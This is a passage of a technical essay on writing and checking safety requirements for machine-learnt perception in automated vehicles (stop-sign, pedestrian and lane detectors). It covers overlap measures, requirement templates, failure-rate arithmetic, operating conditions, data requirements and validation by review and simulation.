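Keeping the error within 1.2 metres would require an IoU of about 0.97. If the image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 50 degrees, a sign 75 centimetres across is about 13 pixels wide at 80 metres. The size of the box would then have to be correct to a fifth of a pixel. People cannot draw labels that precisely, so a test against hand-drawn labels could not check the requirement. The distance would have to come from somewhere else, such as a second camera, a laser sensor or a map, and the 1.2-metre limit should apply to whichever component combines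 those sources.

Overlap can also be far too strict. With the same camera, a box of the right size placed 14 pixels to one side does not touch the sign, so its IoU is 0 even though the sideways error is 0.8 metres, within the limit of 1.2 metres.

Paterson and colleagues recognise that somebody must justify the threshold. They propose measuring distances in the development images and showing that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. As worded, this check would show that every box rejected for poor overlap is also too far out in metres, so the ML requirement is no stricter than it needs to be. Safety depends on the converse, that every accepted box is close enough. The check would not reveal the box with an IoU of 0.5, which passes a typical overlap test but is 23 metres out. The wording may be a slip, but a team that followed it literally would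 collect the wrong evidence.

#### The pedestrian crossing

The pedestrian example in the AMLAS guidance has a similar problem. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) required a detector to place people within 50 centimetres of their actual position. They also required the boxes labelling pedestrians in the data set to contain the whole person and be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary in any dimension. In the guidance, Hawkins and colleagues present the 10 per cent limit as a requirement on the model's output. Taken alone, this limit sets no minimum size, so a box around only a pedestrian's foot would comply.

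The limit suits sideways position, since 10 per cent of a person's width is only a few centimetres, but it does not suit distance estimated from height. A box that is 10 per cent too tall would place a pedestrian who is 50 metres away at 45.5 metres, which is nine times the permitted error. The car in the example has a stereo camera, which can measure distance by comparing two views, so it need not estimate distance from the box's height. The requirement does not mention this, so a reader can only learn it from the design.

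Gauerhof and colleagues also required that the detector miss a pedestrian in no more than one in five frames of a video sequence. They tested their model with the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm rates. It was 29 per cent for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. These results look poor, but they do not show whether the model met the requirement, because they do not track individual pedestrians from frame to frame. The researchers acknowledge that they lacked the software to produce that evidence. The test would also exclude a 1.7-metre adult 50 metres away, who would measure about 47 pixels with the camera assumed above, just under the 50-pixel minimum.

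#### Measures closer to the hazard

IoU gives the same score to errors with very different consequences. A box that puts an obstacle too near may cause early braking, while one that puts it too far away may cause a collision. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) therefore changes the matching rule so that a detection does not count as a match if it places the object's nearest surface too far away by more than a set margin. This rule suits a vehicle approaching an obstacle, but needless braking can also be dangerous, so a requirement should limit errors in both directions and can set the two limits separately.

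*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) raises the related problem of a bounding box that fails to cover the side of an obstacle that faces the car. The paper scores boxes against simple geometric constraints and compares the scores with collision rates in simulation. This comparison is worth copying because it tests whether better scores go with fewer collisions.

Later software can also correct some errors by enlarging each box. *Unaligned but Safe* (2022) works out how much enlargement guarantees that the box covers the whole object, given a minimum IoU. For example, if a box covers exactly the left half of a pedestrian, its IoU is 0.5, and the software would have to triple the box's width, keeping the same centre, to cover the right half. Tripling the width of every box would leave the vehicle few gaps to drive through, so the team would probably need a higher minimum IoU as well.

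Another option is to define failure in metres. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers software that must judge a lane detector frame by frame. Average precision describes a whole data set, and applying it to one frame mixes up missed lanes, false lanes, confidence ranking and shape errors. The researchers instead count a frame as a failure when the average shape error of the matched lanes exceeds half a metre. They consider only lanes that the detector reports with a confidence of at least 0.30 and that are within 25 metres of the car. Readers can tell from this definition which frames failed, but a lane that the detector misses completely needs a separate rule because it has no match to measure.

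### A sentence structure for learnt components

After choosing a good measure, engineers must still word the requirement. They often use templates so that they do not omit essential parts. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) test a well-known template, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), on a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. A typical EARS requirement would state that when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output the detected lane positions to the lane tracker, the software that follows the lane over time.

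The sentence is clear, and for conventional software it might be enough. A learnt detector could comply with it by sending the tracker positions that are wrong, since the sentence contains no limit on errors. It also leaves open how often the detector may fail, for how long and in what conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a structure with a place for each missing part:

[context] [condition] [metric] SHALL [relation] [acceptance criteria] [input number] [probability of failure] [confidence]

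- The context is the part of the ODD in which the requirement applies.
- The condition is the situation that brings it into force.
- The metric is a quantity that testers can measure on the model's output, such as sideways error.
- The relation and acceptance criteria set the limit, such as "not exceed 0.66 metres".
- The input number is the frame or run of frames over which testers apply the limit.
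- The probability of failure limits how often the model may break the requirement.
- The confidence expresses uncertainty about the requirement, including its probability of failure.

Confidence is the least settled part. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it as when the condition must hold, for example always or at least 90 per cent of the time, and leave the details to later work. A requirement should state separately how often a model must succeed and how sure testers must be of that figure. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) does this for a laser-based detector. It limits the average share of wrong detections among those the system accepts, then sets the probability with which that limit must hold. For example, a team might require that at most 1 per cent of accepted detections are wrong on average, with 95 per cent confidence.

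#### Where the probability goes

The structure extends a template from NASA's Formal Requirement Elicitation Tool (FRET), which turns restricted English into logical formulas that software can check. The original had no way to express probability. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, added one and found that its position in the sentence changes the meaning. Consider two versions of a requirement for detecting another aircraft on the runway:

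- With probability above 0.99, if an aircraft is on the runway, the detector reports it.
- If an aircraft is on the runway, then with probability above 0.99 the detector reports it.

Suppose an aircraft is on the runway at one landing in 1,000 and the detector misses it every time. A requirement that states the probability before the condition holds at 99.9 per cent of landings, because it is trivially true whenever the runway is clear. A requirement that states it after the condition fails completely, so Mavridou and colleagues put the probability there, next to the required response and its timing.

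They also distinguish "upon", which triggers the response once when a condition becomes true, from "whenever", which triggers it at every moment the condition remains true. If a detector must report a pedestrian "upon" the pedestrian coming within 50 metres, it might satisfy the requirement with one detection and then lose them. In FRET, "when" means the same as "upon", which many readers would not guess.

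The tool could express 313 of 370 requirements from published sources, and all 21 from an industrial project on aircraft taxiing, take-off and landing. Confirming that the formulas for those 21 matched what the engineers meant still took about 30 hours of discussion. A template forces engineers to enter a number, but people still have to check that the number is right. One of the English originals called for detection of a runway incursion with a probability "greater than 0.99%", a threshold below one in 100, while the formal version has 0.9999.

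### From 10⁻⁸ per hour to recall and precision

Shahbeigi and colleagues use their lane-centring example to connect a safety target for the whole car to figures that a model developer can test. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres per second, about 112 km/h, in a lane 3.7 metres wide. A learnt model finds the lane markings, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre, and a controller steers.

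| Level | Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Stay within the safe drivable area | Failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Error in sideways position not above 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row | Failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Tracker not to rely on earlier detections for too long | 0.94 seconds |
| Model | Classification accuracy | At least 0.889 |
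| Model | Recall | Above 0.910 |
| Model | Precision | Above 0.995 |
| Model | Mean squared error of correctly detected markings | Below 0.66 metres |

Each row gives a quantity and a limit, and the paper links each model requirement to the ones above it. That makes the links easy to check, and several do not hold. The calculations below are not in the paper.

**The error limit of 0.027.** To allow for errors that persist, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the chance of an error grows by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame. They require the probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, without giving a unit of time, and find that the initial error rate p must be below 0.027. The following product reproduces their figure:

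p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Each factor is meant to be the probability that one more frame is wrong. A probability cannot exceed 1, but with p at 0.027 the factors do so after 75 frames, and the last is about 27. Capping them at 1 would raise the permitted error rate from 2.7 per cent to about 24 per cent, so the mistake made the limit stricter than the model of errors supports.

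The limit also barely depends on the safety target. Making the target 100 times stricter lowers the limit only from 2.70 to 2.61 per cent, while changing the growth factor from 1.05 to 1.06 halves it. The growth factor is an assumption, so the limit mostly reflects that choice.

A maximum error rate of 0.027 means accuracy must be at least 0.973. The paper sets the accuracy threshold at 0.889, which allows four times as many errors, and explains that other parts of the design and validation results justify the looser figure. It does not calculate how much they contribute. The engineers may have good reasons for choosing 0.889, but the figure is a judgement that the paper's derivation does not support.

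The paper obtains its recall and precision figures from two limits. The first is the figure of 0.027. The second allows the model to report no marking in at most 79.8 per cent of frames, so that it does not go 94 frames in a row without reporting one. 0.798 to the power of 94 is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the second limit is based on frames being independent, although the first is based on errors persisting. Applying the growth formula to 94 frames would reduce the second limit from 79.8 per cent to about 8 per cent.

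Meeting the recall and precision requirements does not guarantee that a model stays within the derived limit of 0.027 either. Suppose 950 of 1,000 frames contain a marking, and the model finds 865 of them, misses 85 and makes 4 false reports. Its recall is 0.911 and its precision 0.995, so it meets both requirements, and the accuracy requirement as well. Yet it is wrong in 8.9 per cent of frames, more than three times the limit.

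A mean squared error is measured in square metres here, so its limit cannot be 0.66 metres. If the intended limit was 0.66 square metres, the typical error could reach 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the perception requirement allows. If the typical error was meant to be at most 0.66 metres, the limit on the mean squared error should be 0.44 square metres. An average would be a poor measure in either case. A model that placed the markings 1 metre out for 1,000 frames in a row, and perfectly in the other 99,000, would have a mean squared error of 0.01 square metres. It would pass easily, even though its run of errors was about seven times as long as the 143-frame limit.

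These problems undermine the claim that recall of 0.910 and precision of 0.995 follow from a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour. No safety case should present the figures as derived from that target, and other projects should not copy them. A lane detector with those scores would not necessarily be dangerous, because the tracker and the controller might correct enough of its errors. The problems also do not affect the sentence structure used for the requirements. The paper is a short case study that leaves its full derivations to later work, but it sets out its steps, so a reader can find the mistakes with a calculator. A reader cannot check the 0.90 in the stop-sign example this way, because the paper gives no calculation for it.

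Regardless of the above, Shahbeigi and colleagues also require developers to remove systematic failures instead of setting an acceptable rate for them, and to repeat the safety process if validation reveals one that testers can reproduce.

### A checklist for a well-worded requirement

The checklist combines the elements that Shahbeigi and colleagues propose with those whose absence caused problems in the examples. The right-hand column applies it to the stop-sign detector, with illustrative figures and the assumption that a stereo camera supplies the distance.

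| Element | What to settle | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD in which the requirement applies | UK roads in daylight, at up to 50 km/h |
| Condition | What brings it into force, and whether it applies once or continuously | Every frame in which a stop sign on the planned path is 20 to 80 metres ahead |
| Ground truth | Which labels decide what is real | Signs marked under the written labelling policy, with a second check of apparent false alarms in case the labellers missed a real sign |
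| Measure | A quantity with a unit, and separate measures for existence and position | Share of frames with a detection; sideways error in pixels |
| Matching rule | How close a report must be to count as correct | Centre of the box within 10 pixels of the labelled centre |
| Operating point | The confidence threshold at which the system acts | One threshold, fixed before the final test |
| Limit | The worst acceptable value, in each direction where the harm differs | Detection in at least 95 per cent of frames |
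| Number of inputs | Whether the limit applies to a frame, a sequence or the whole test set | Each approach to a sign, counted separately |
| Probability of failure | How often the model may fall short, and per what | Fewer than one approach in 10,000 |
| Confidence | How sure the evidence must make testers of that probability | 95 per cent |
| False alarms | A matching limit on the opposite error | At most one false alert per 1,000 km, after the software has combined frames |
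| Justification | The higher requirement it serves, and a calculation that runs from meeting this one to meeting that one | Stopping distance at 50 km/h on a wet road, and the number of frames the decision software needs |

The unit of a probability requirement needs as much care as the number. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* states its limit on missed signs per taxi operation, so testers know to count taxi operations. A probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ with no unit could apply to a frame, a sequence or an hour. At 100 frames a second (94 frames in 0.94 seconds), an hour contains 360,000 frames, so choosing frames or hours as the unit changes the requirement by a factor of 360,000.

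## Stating the conditions and turning them into data requirements

The stop-sign checklist gives the context as UK roads in daylight. This includes both a clear June morning and a December afternoon with rain on the windscreen and low sun behind a sign half hidden by a hedge. Learner drivers do not have to pass a test in each of these conditions. Anyone who can read a stop sign in good light can usually read one that is wet, tilted or partly hidden, and a driver who cannot see well generally knows it and slows down.

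Developers cannot expect the same of a learnt model. Training fits the model to one set of images and does nothing to ensure that it works on images that look different. The pedestrian detector that Gauerhof and colleagues tested shows how much conditions can matter. For people 100 to 200 pixels tall, its log-average miss rate was 8 per cent when they were in full view and 26 per cent when more than three quarters of the body was hidden. For people 50 to 75 pixels tall, the figures were 47 and 62 per cent. The miss rate was higher for the largest pedestrians, those over 400 pixels tall (11 per cent), than for those between 200 and 400 pixels (7 per cent), which a driver would not expect.

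A robustness requirement therefore has to specify the conditions in which the model must keep meeting its performance requirements. Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that robustness still has no formal definition, and that researchers concentrate on different kinds, such as resistance to image noise in vision or to typing errors in text. In practice, the requirement is only as clear as its list of conditions. Gauerhof and colleagues began with a requirement that the detector perform "in all situations Ego may encounter" (Ego is the car) within the ODD. Because this covers every situation without listing them, a tester could never tell when the testing was finished.

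### Listing the conditions

AMLAS and the later work by Shahbeigi and colleagues together suggest a procedure:

1. List the features that vary. Hawkins and colleagues suggest looking at differences among the people or things in the domain (such as patients' ethnicity), at outside influences such as weather, and at the known weaknesses of the technology.
2. Agree the range of each feature with people who know the domain, and divide it into levels.
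3. Exclude the features that do not affect the model, and record the reason for each.
4. Combine the remaining levels, leaving out combinations that cannot occur.

Paterson and colleagues apply the first two steps to the stop-sign detector and require the mean average precision of 0.90 to hold across six features. The right-hand column of the table, which is not from their work, lists what a team would still have to settle.

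| Feature | Levels | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | Millimetres per hour, and whether drops on the windscreen count |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high | Visibility in metres |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 | What the angle is measured from, and whether headlights count |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | Light levels, and whether there are street lamps |
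| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% | Which part of the sign is hidden |
| Damage | None, minor, severe | Whether this means fading, bending, graffiti or all three |

The levels have to suit the task. Weather forecasters speak of fog when visibility falls below 1 kilometre, but a sign 80 metres away is still easy to see at that visibility. For this detector, the fog levels should probably divide the range below about 200 metres.

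The table also leaves out sensor faults, although Hawkins and colleagues count them as part of robustness. Gauerhof and colleagues include them, noting that a camera lens gets scratched over the years and that the detector must cope with normal wear.

Loose names for conditions can make a test look more thorough than it was. Gauerhof and colleagues reported separate results for snow, but their images showed snow only on the ground, not falling. The detector missed 39 per cent of small pedestrians in full view in these images, compared with 47 per cent overall. A team that had listed only "snow" as a condition could mark it as tested without learning how the detector performs in a snowstorm.

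Excluding a feature needs as much care as including one. Shahbeigi and colleagues give the example of a lane detector, for which road surface quality matters but air temperature may not. They ask engineers to tag excluded features and keep them in the ODD description, so that later readers can see that somebody considered them. Writing down the reason for an exclusion also lets others challenge it, for example by pointing out that freezing temperatures put frost on the windscreen.

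### How many images the combinations need

The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Suppose a team wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that recall is at least 95 per cent in every one of them. If the true recall were only 95 per cent, the chance of detecting the sign in n independent images in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This first drops below 5 per cent at n = 59:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

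Each combination therefore needs at least 59 images, and the whole table about 102,000. (This calculation and the others in this part are not from AMLAS.) The images have to be independent, so 59 frames from one approach to one sign would not be enough. These images are for testing, and the team needs separate ones for training.

The figure of 59 assumes that the detector misses nothing. A detector with 99 per cent recall in every combination exceeds the requirement, but it would miss at least one sign in about 45 per cent of the combinations and so fail roughly 770 of them. If the team allows up to two misses per combination, it needs 124 images for each instead of 59, or about 214,000 in all. The same detector would then pass in about 87 per cent of combinations.

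Finding the images may be harder than paying for them. Suppose that heavy rain, thick fog, darkness, a severely damaged sign and a half-hidden sign each occur on one approach in 20, independently of one another. All five would then occur together on one approach in 3.2 million. Collecting 59 such cases by driving around would take about 190 million approaches on average, which is impractical for any team.

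### Ways to reduce the number

The easiest way to reduce the number of combinations is to remove impossible ones. If only the sun causes glare, no image can combine glare with darkness, which eliminates 432 combinations. Removing a whole feature eliminates more, since dropping one with four levels cuts the total to a quarter. Adding a three-level feature for snow would raise the total to 5,184.

| Approach | Combinations | Images at 59 each |
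|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,728 | About 102,000 |
| Without sun glare in the dark | 1,296 | About 76,000 |
| One feature changed at a time | 16 | 944 |
| Every pair of levels | Fewer than 20 | Fewer than 1,200 |

Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the ODD into partial operational domains. Engineers start with a simple domain, such as a motorway in sunshine, and write the performance requirements for it. They then add domains that differ from it in at least one respect, such as rain, until the domains together cover every part of the ODD that affects the model. If testing shows that another feature matters, they add it and update the requirements. Each performance requirement lists the domains where it applies, whereas in AMLAS engineers write robustness requirements separately.

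This gives the work an order and a stopping point, but the saving depends on how engineers choose the domains. If they change one feature at a time, the AMLAS table needs only 16 domains, the starting one and 15 others, but none of these combines fog with a half-hidden sign. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of signs in clear conditions, 4 per cent in fog and 4 per cent when a hedge hides half the sign, and passes all three tests. If the extra misses from each condition add up, it will miss 7 per cent of signs when both conditions apply, and fail.

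Judging by Gauerhof and colleagues' results, adding the separate effects of two conditions seems a reasonable first guess at their combined effect. In their tests, small size added 39 points to the miss rate and heavy obstruction added 18, which predicts a rate of 65 per cent for the two together; the measured rate was 62 per cent. However, the tests covered only one detector and two features, and other conditions may worsen each other's effects.

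Software testers often compromise by choosing combinations that include every pair of levels at least once. For this table, fewer than 20 carefully chosen combinations are enough. These tests may still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Paterson and colleagues give an obscured sign in fog and low light as an example of a case known to be difficult for human drivers or earlier systems. It is therefore sensible to cover all the pairs and then add every larger combination that domain experts or the hazard analysis identify as dangerous.

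Situation coverage, which Shahbeigi and colleagues took up in a separate paper in 2025, generally means listing the situations a system may meet and recording what share of them the tests have included. This helps testers find and fill gaps, but a high percentage is easy to misread. Coverage of 90 per cent would leave out about 173 of the 1,728 combinations, probably the rare, difficult ones. A situation also counts as covered after a single test, although one success is far weaker evidence than 59.

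Developers can use simulation to make up for a shortage of images. Paterson and colleagues describe developers adding synthetic examples to a data set with too little heavy rain, and they suggest altering existing photographs to create rare combinations of conditions for the final tests. Gauerhof and colleagues warn that artificial images must closely resemble real ones. Hawkins and colleagues add that the simulator may need its own assurance process, and that developers should record its settings so that others can repeat the work.

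Before relying on simulated images of a downpour, a team could check the simulator by comparing miss rates on real and simulated images of ordinary rain, since it has plenty of both. The team should also avoid using the same software to add rain to the training and test images. Otherwise a detector may score well because it has learnt what that program's rain looks like. 59 rainy versions of one photograph show only one sign in one place, so they don't count as 59 independent images.

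### Using human sight to set the limits

A list of conditions does not specify how much fog or blur the model should have to withstand. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) ran experiments to quantify their rule that a model should cope with any distortion that people can.

The researchers worked with eight distortions, including blur, frost, low contrast and image noise. They needed a common scale because the same setting can have opposite effects on different images. For example, brightening may reveal a car in a dark image but hide one in a pale image. They therefore used published measures of image quality to compare each distorted image with its original, and scored the change from 0, for no visible loss of quality, up to 1.

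About 2,000 people recruited online then judged whether images contained a car. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each type of distortion, the researchers used 1,000 distorted images and 1,000 originals from the main set of photographs. Five people judged each image, which produced 80,000 answers in total. The researchers then grouped the images by score and looked for the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

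For frost, that point was 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a model's accuracy on images with up to that much frost must be no lower than on the originals. A second requirement, with a limit of 0.91 for frost, is that the model should give the same answers as it did on the originals. Like the invariants described earlier, it needs no labels. The limits for accuracy ranged from 0.48 for random colour changes to 0.98 for blur. On a second set of images with much lower resolution, the accuracy limit for frost was only 0.61, so a team would have to repeat the experiment for images unlike those already studied.

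None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but on the main set no model's accuracy fell by more than about half a percentage point. For example, adding noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, from 99.5 to 99.1 per cent. The largest fall was on the low-resolution pictures, where changes of contrast reduced one model's accuracy from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent.

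The pass mark was also strict. The test required 95 per cent confidence that a model was no less accurate on distorted images than on undistorted ones. A model equally accurate on both would fail about 95 times in 100. A usable requirement would state how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable.

Even so, the small losses are only partly reassuring, because accuracy here counts every correct answer, including "no car". Suppose one test image in 50 contains a car. If all of ResNet50's additional errors were missed cars, a 0.45-point fall in accuracy would mean it missed more than a fifth of the cars it had found before. A safety requirement should therefore apply the human limit to recall, the proportion of cars that the model finds.

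The limit depends on how the researchers ran the experiment. They gave participants 200 milliseconds to look so that the comparison with machines would be fair, but a driver can look for longer and may recognise a car through thicker frost. An experiment with few participants may also fail to detect a real drop in human accuracy, which would raise the limit and make the requirement on the model stricter.

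A deeper objection is that people and models fail on different images. Hu and colleagues show eight distorted photographs that people read easily, but ResNet50 failed to recognise the car in three of them. The requirement is meant to find such failures, so they do not count against it, but they do mean that testers cannot use the human limit to predict where in the permitted range a model will fail. An average over the whole range may hide poor performance in part of it, so testers should report results for each band of distortion separately.

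Some failures have nothing to do with picture quality. *PCICF* (2025), which proposes a way of classifying pedestrian crossings, reports an example from ISO 21448 in which a detector ignores a skateboarder because skateboarders move faster than the pedestrians in the training data. Any driver would see the skateboarder, but testing with frost or blur would not reveal the fault. Experiments with people can set the minimum range for each distortion, but the team has to find conditions like this one by other means, such as hazard analysis.

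### The four data properties

Once the conditions are in writing, the team can work out what images it needs. AMLAS calls for data requirements under four headings, which come from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019). Relevant data match the place and task the model is intended for. Complete data cover the range of conditions in that place. Accurate data have correct labels and measurements. Balanced data contain enough examples of each class and feature relative to the others.

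Completeness and balance are easy to confuse. The team judges completeness by comparing the data with the conditions in which the system will operate, and balance by comparing parts of the data set with each other. A set of 10,000 images with pedestrians and 10,000 without is balanced between those two classes, but if every image was taken at noon, the set is incomplete for a system that will also operate at night.

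Gauerhof and colleagues wrote 14 data requirements for their pedestrian detector and then checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, against them. The table gives one requirement for each heading.

| Heading | Requirement | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Crossings are of a type found on UK roads | Not met: the videos come from North America and Eastern Europe, and show no pelican crossings |
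| Completeness | Images show a sufficient range of distances from the crossing, up to the distance at which the car must decide to stop | Not met: most pedestrians are very close to the car, which has to decide at 50 metres |
| Accuracy | Every pedestrian in the data has a correct label | Unknown: the publishers name their labelling software but do not explain how they checked the labels |
| Balance | Each relevant class and feature has comparable representation | Unknown: the team had no control over, and little information about, how many examples of each feature there were |

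The researchers found other gaps. The ODD included fog, but none of the images did. The images also showed nobody running, carrying an umbrella or visibly disabled. The camera's resolution and position in the car, however, were close enough to the planned vehicle's. The researchers concluded that a public data set such as this one cannot satisfy the safety requirements, though it can help a team to refine them. The exercise produced a specific list of images to collect.

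Several of the requirements are still too vague. All five under completeness ask for a "sufficient" range of something or for "sufficient" examples, and two people could look at the same images and disagree about whether the images comply. The team could use the earlier arithmetic to replace "sufficient" with a number, for instance by requiring test images of at least 59 different wheelchair users between 40 and 60 metres away. It should also record which safety requirement each data requirement supports. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* does this in a table, so a reader can see whether any safety requirement has no data requirement supporting it.

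#### Relevance

In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues suppose that developers collected their images in Germany and propose removing any road signs that do not exist in Britain. That may not be enough, because German traffic drives on the right, so most of the remaining signs stand on the opposite side of the road from British ones. Developers could mirror the photographs, but then the word on every stop sign would read backwards. A relevance requirement should therefore cover where the sign appears in the picture as well as what kind of sign it is.

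#### Completeness

Ranges taken from the wrong group can leave out the cases that matter most. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a model that predicts the life expectancy of patients with liver failure. They note that the normal ranges of the relevant blood tests are known, and suggest that the data should at least include patients with bilirubin levels from 5.13 to 32.49 (they give no unit, but the figures fit micromoles per litre). People with liver failure often have levels several times the upper figure, so a data set could meet this requirement without including any of the sickest patients, for whom a wrong prediction may do the most harm.

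#### Accuracy

A written labelling policy defines what counts as a pedestrian, but how labellers resolve disagreements also affects the result. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a model that examined images of the eye. When the researchers replaced majority-vote labels from three retinal specialists with labels the same specialists settled by adjudication, the model's errors fell by 30 per cent. An accuracy requirement for medical images could therefore specify how experts reach a decision and how many of them look at each image.

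#### Balance

A data set that is balanced in one respect can be badly skewed in another. Hawkins and colleagues report that men made up 93.6 per cent of the patients in the data for a DeepMind model that detects acute kidney failure, although doctors would use the model for women too. Balancing the numbers of patients with and without kidney failure would not have corrected the shortage of women.

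Developers can also meet a balance requirement without collecting more examples of rare classes. Paterson and colleagues require an equal number of examples of every sign in the Highway Code. In their example, some signs warning of particular wild animals are rare, so the developers merge them into a single class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. The class sizes then match, but the model can no longer distinguish one animal warning from another. This is probably harmless if the car responds to all of them in the same way. Merging stop signs with give-way signs, however, would remove a distinction that the car needs. Before merging classes, the team should check that the hazard is the same for each.

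These demands apply mainly to the data developers use to build the model. Paterson and colleagues say that the data for final verification need not be balanced or complete, and will tend to contain a higher share of difficult but realistic cases than occurs naturally.

### Data as the specification

Banks and Ashmore's proposal to treat the training data as the detailed requirements has considerable merit. Labelled photographs contain details of posture, clothing and light that nobody could put into words, and a model trained on them may behave much as its developers intend in common situations.

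The approach fails for rare events. Suppose a pedestrian is lying in the road in one image in 10,000. A training set of 100,000 images would contain about ten examples, and a model that missed all ten would lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Training reduces the average error, so it has little effect on errors that barely change the average. Developers can give the ten images more weight or collect more like them, but first they have to learn from the hazard analysis that these images matter. If the event is so rare that the training set contains no examples, nobody inspecting the set would notice that anything was missing.

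Labels also usually leave out how severe a mistake would be. Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that missing a speed-limit sign is less dangerous on an empty motorway than on a busy one. The two images may have identical labels, and a standard training program would treat both errors alike.

Gauerhof and colleagues could tell that fog was missing from the driving videos because they had a written ODD that included it. If the videos had been the specification, there would have been nothing to compare them with, and a detector that failed to recognise anybody in fog would still have met the specification.

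For a rare event that could cause serious harm, the team needs a written requirement before it looks for data. It can then stage the event on a closed road with dummies, simulate it, or ask other organisations for recordings. If the team still cannot obtain enough examples to train and test the model, it has to exclude the event from the ODD or have another component handle it.

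## Checking that the requirements are the right ones

The team has written down how often and in what conditions the detector must be right, and what data it needs. It still has to check whether a trained model meets these requirements (verification) and whether the requirements capture what is needed for safety (validation). *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, describes verification as checking that developers built the system correctly, and validation as checking that they built the right system.

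A model can pass the first check and fail the second, as the hospital algorithm described earlier did by predicting patients' costs instead of their health needs.

AMLAS places validation in its second stage, before anyone collects data or trains a model, when a mistake is still easy to correct. Hawkins and colleagues name two common methods, expert review and simulation.

### Expert review

Hawkins and colleagues ask domain experts to read all the documentation and judge whether the requirements will deliver safe operation, but they do not say who should attend or what to ask. The safety-argument templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory are more specific. They use as evidence the minutes of a review by people who know the system, know how its owners will use it, and have experience of testing machine learning.

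For the pedestrian crossing, the meeting would need at least four people:

- a road-safety officer or driving examiner, who knows how people behave at crossings;
- the engineer responsible for the planner, who knows what the car does with each detection;
- a machine-learning developer, who knows exactly what each measure counts;
- the safety engineer who carried out the hazard analysis.

Reviewers should read the ML safety requirements alongside the component safety requirement, the descriptions of the system and its surroundings, the labelling policy and the calculations behind each figure, because reviewers who see only the ML safety requirements have nothing to compare them with.

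Reviewers also fill in missing details, just as drivers do. A road-safety officer who reads "identify pedestrians on or near the crossing" will picture wheelchair users and children on scooters without noticing that the sentence mentions neither. Showing reviewers what the requirements would allow helps, for example with a video in which the detector's boxes are as inaccurate as the limits permit. Somebody should also redo the arithmetic. The lane-centring calculation in the previous part of the work multiplied "probabilities" greater than 1, even though specialists in safety requirements produced it.

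Bloomfield and colleagues organise the search for weaknesses around "defeaters", reasons why a claim in a safety argument might not hold. Suppose the claim is that the requirements cover everyone the car could hit. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as evidence that people also cross between parked cars 30 metres away. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, such as the fact that none of the reviewers has ever used a wheelchair. The team then changes the requirement or records why the doubt does not matter.

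Some questions are particularly good at bringing out unstated assumptions.

| Question for the reviewers | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Does the measure treat two errors alike when their effects differ? | Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph, as Hawkins and colleagues note, but both count as one error |
| What happens to the output next? | In the car that Paterson and colleagues describe, detected objects go into a database of limited size, which has to merge or discard some of them. The car could lose a pedestrian in a crowd after the detector has found her |
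| Could the model recognise something correctly and still cause harm? | Paterson and colleagues imagine a car on a motorway that recognises a sign meant only for vehicles leaving at the junction, puts it in the wrong place and stops on the main carriageway |
| How does the system know that the stated conditions hold? | The National Academies point out that a learnt component that checks for fog will also make errors, so the car may drive outside its ODD without detecting it |
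| What do other people have to do for this to be safe? | Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a requirement that relies on pedestrians always using the crossings |

The team needs to ask the last question again after the system enters service. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that people may change their behaviour in response to an autonomous system. For instance, if pedestrians learn that automated cars always stop, more of them may step out without looking, and the team's figures from older traffic records will no longer apply.

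### Simulating a detector that only just complies

A team can begin simulation before it has a model. The simulator already holds every pedestrian's position, so a short program can stand in for the detector. The program passes these positions to the planner but removes some, shifts others and adds a few false ones, as often as the requirements allow. Hawkins and colleagues describe the method as building a system that meets the requirements and observing what happens in a set of operational scenarios. If the simulated car hits somebody, the requirements are too weak for the rest of the system.

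The artificial detector should be as bad as the requirements permit. If the simulation used a real detector that performed much better than required, a weak requirement would go unnoticed until a later version performed worse and still passed its tests.

#### Ten missed frames out of fifty

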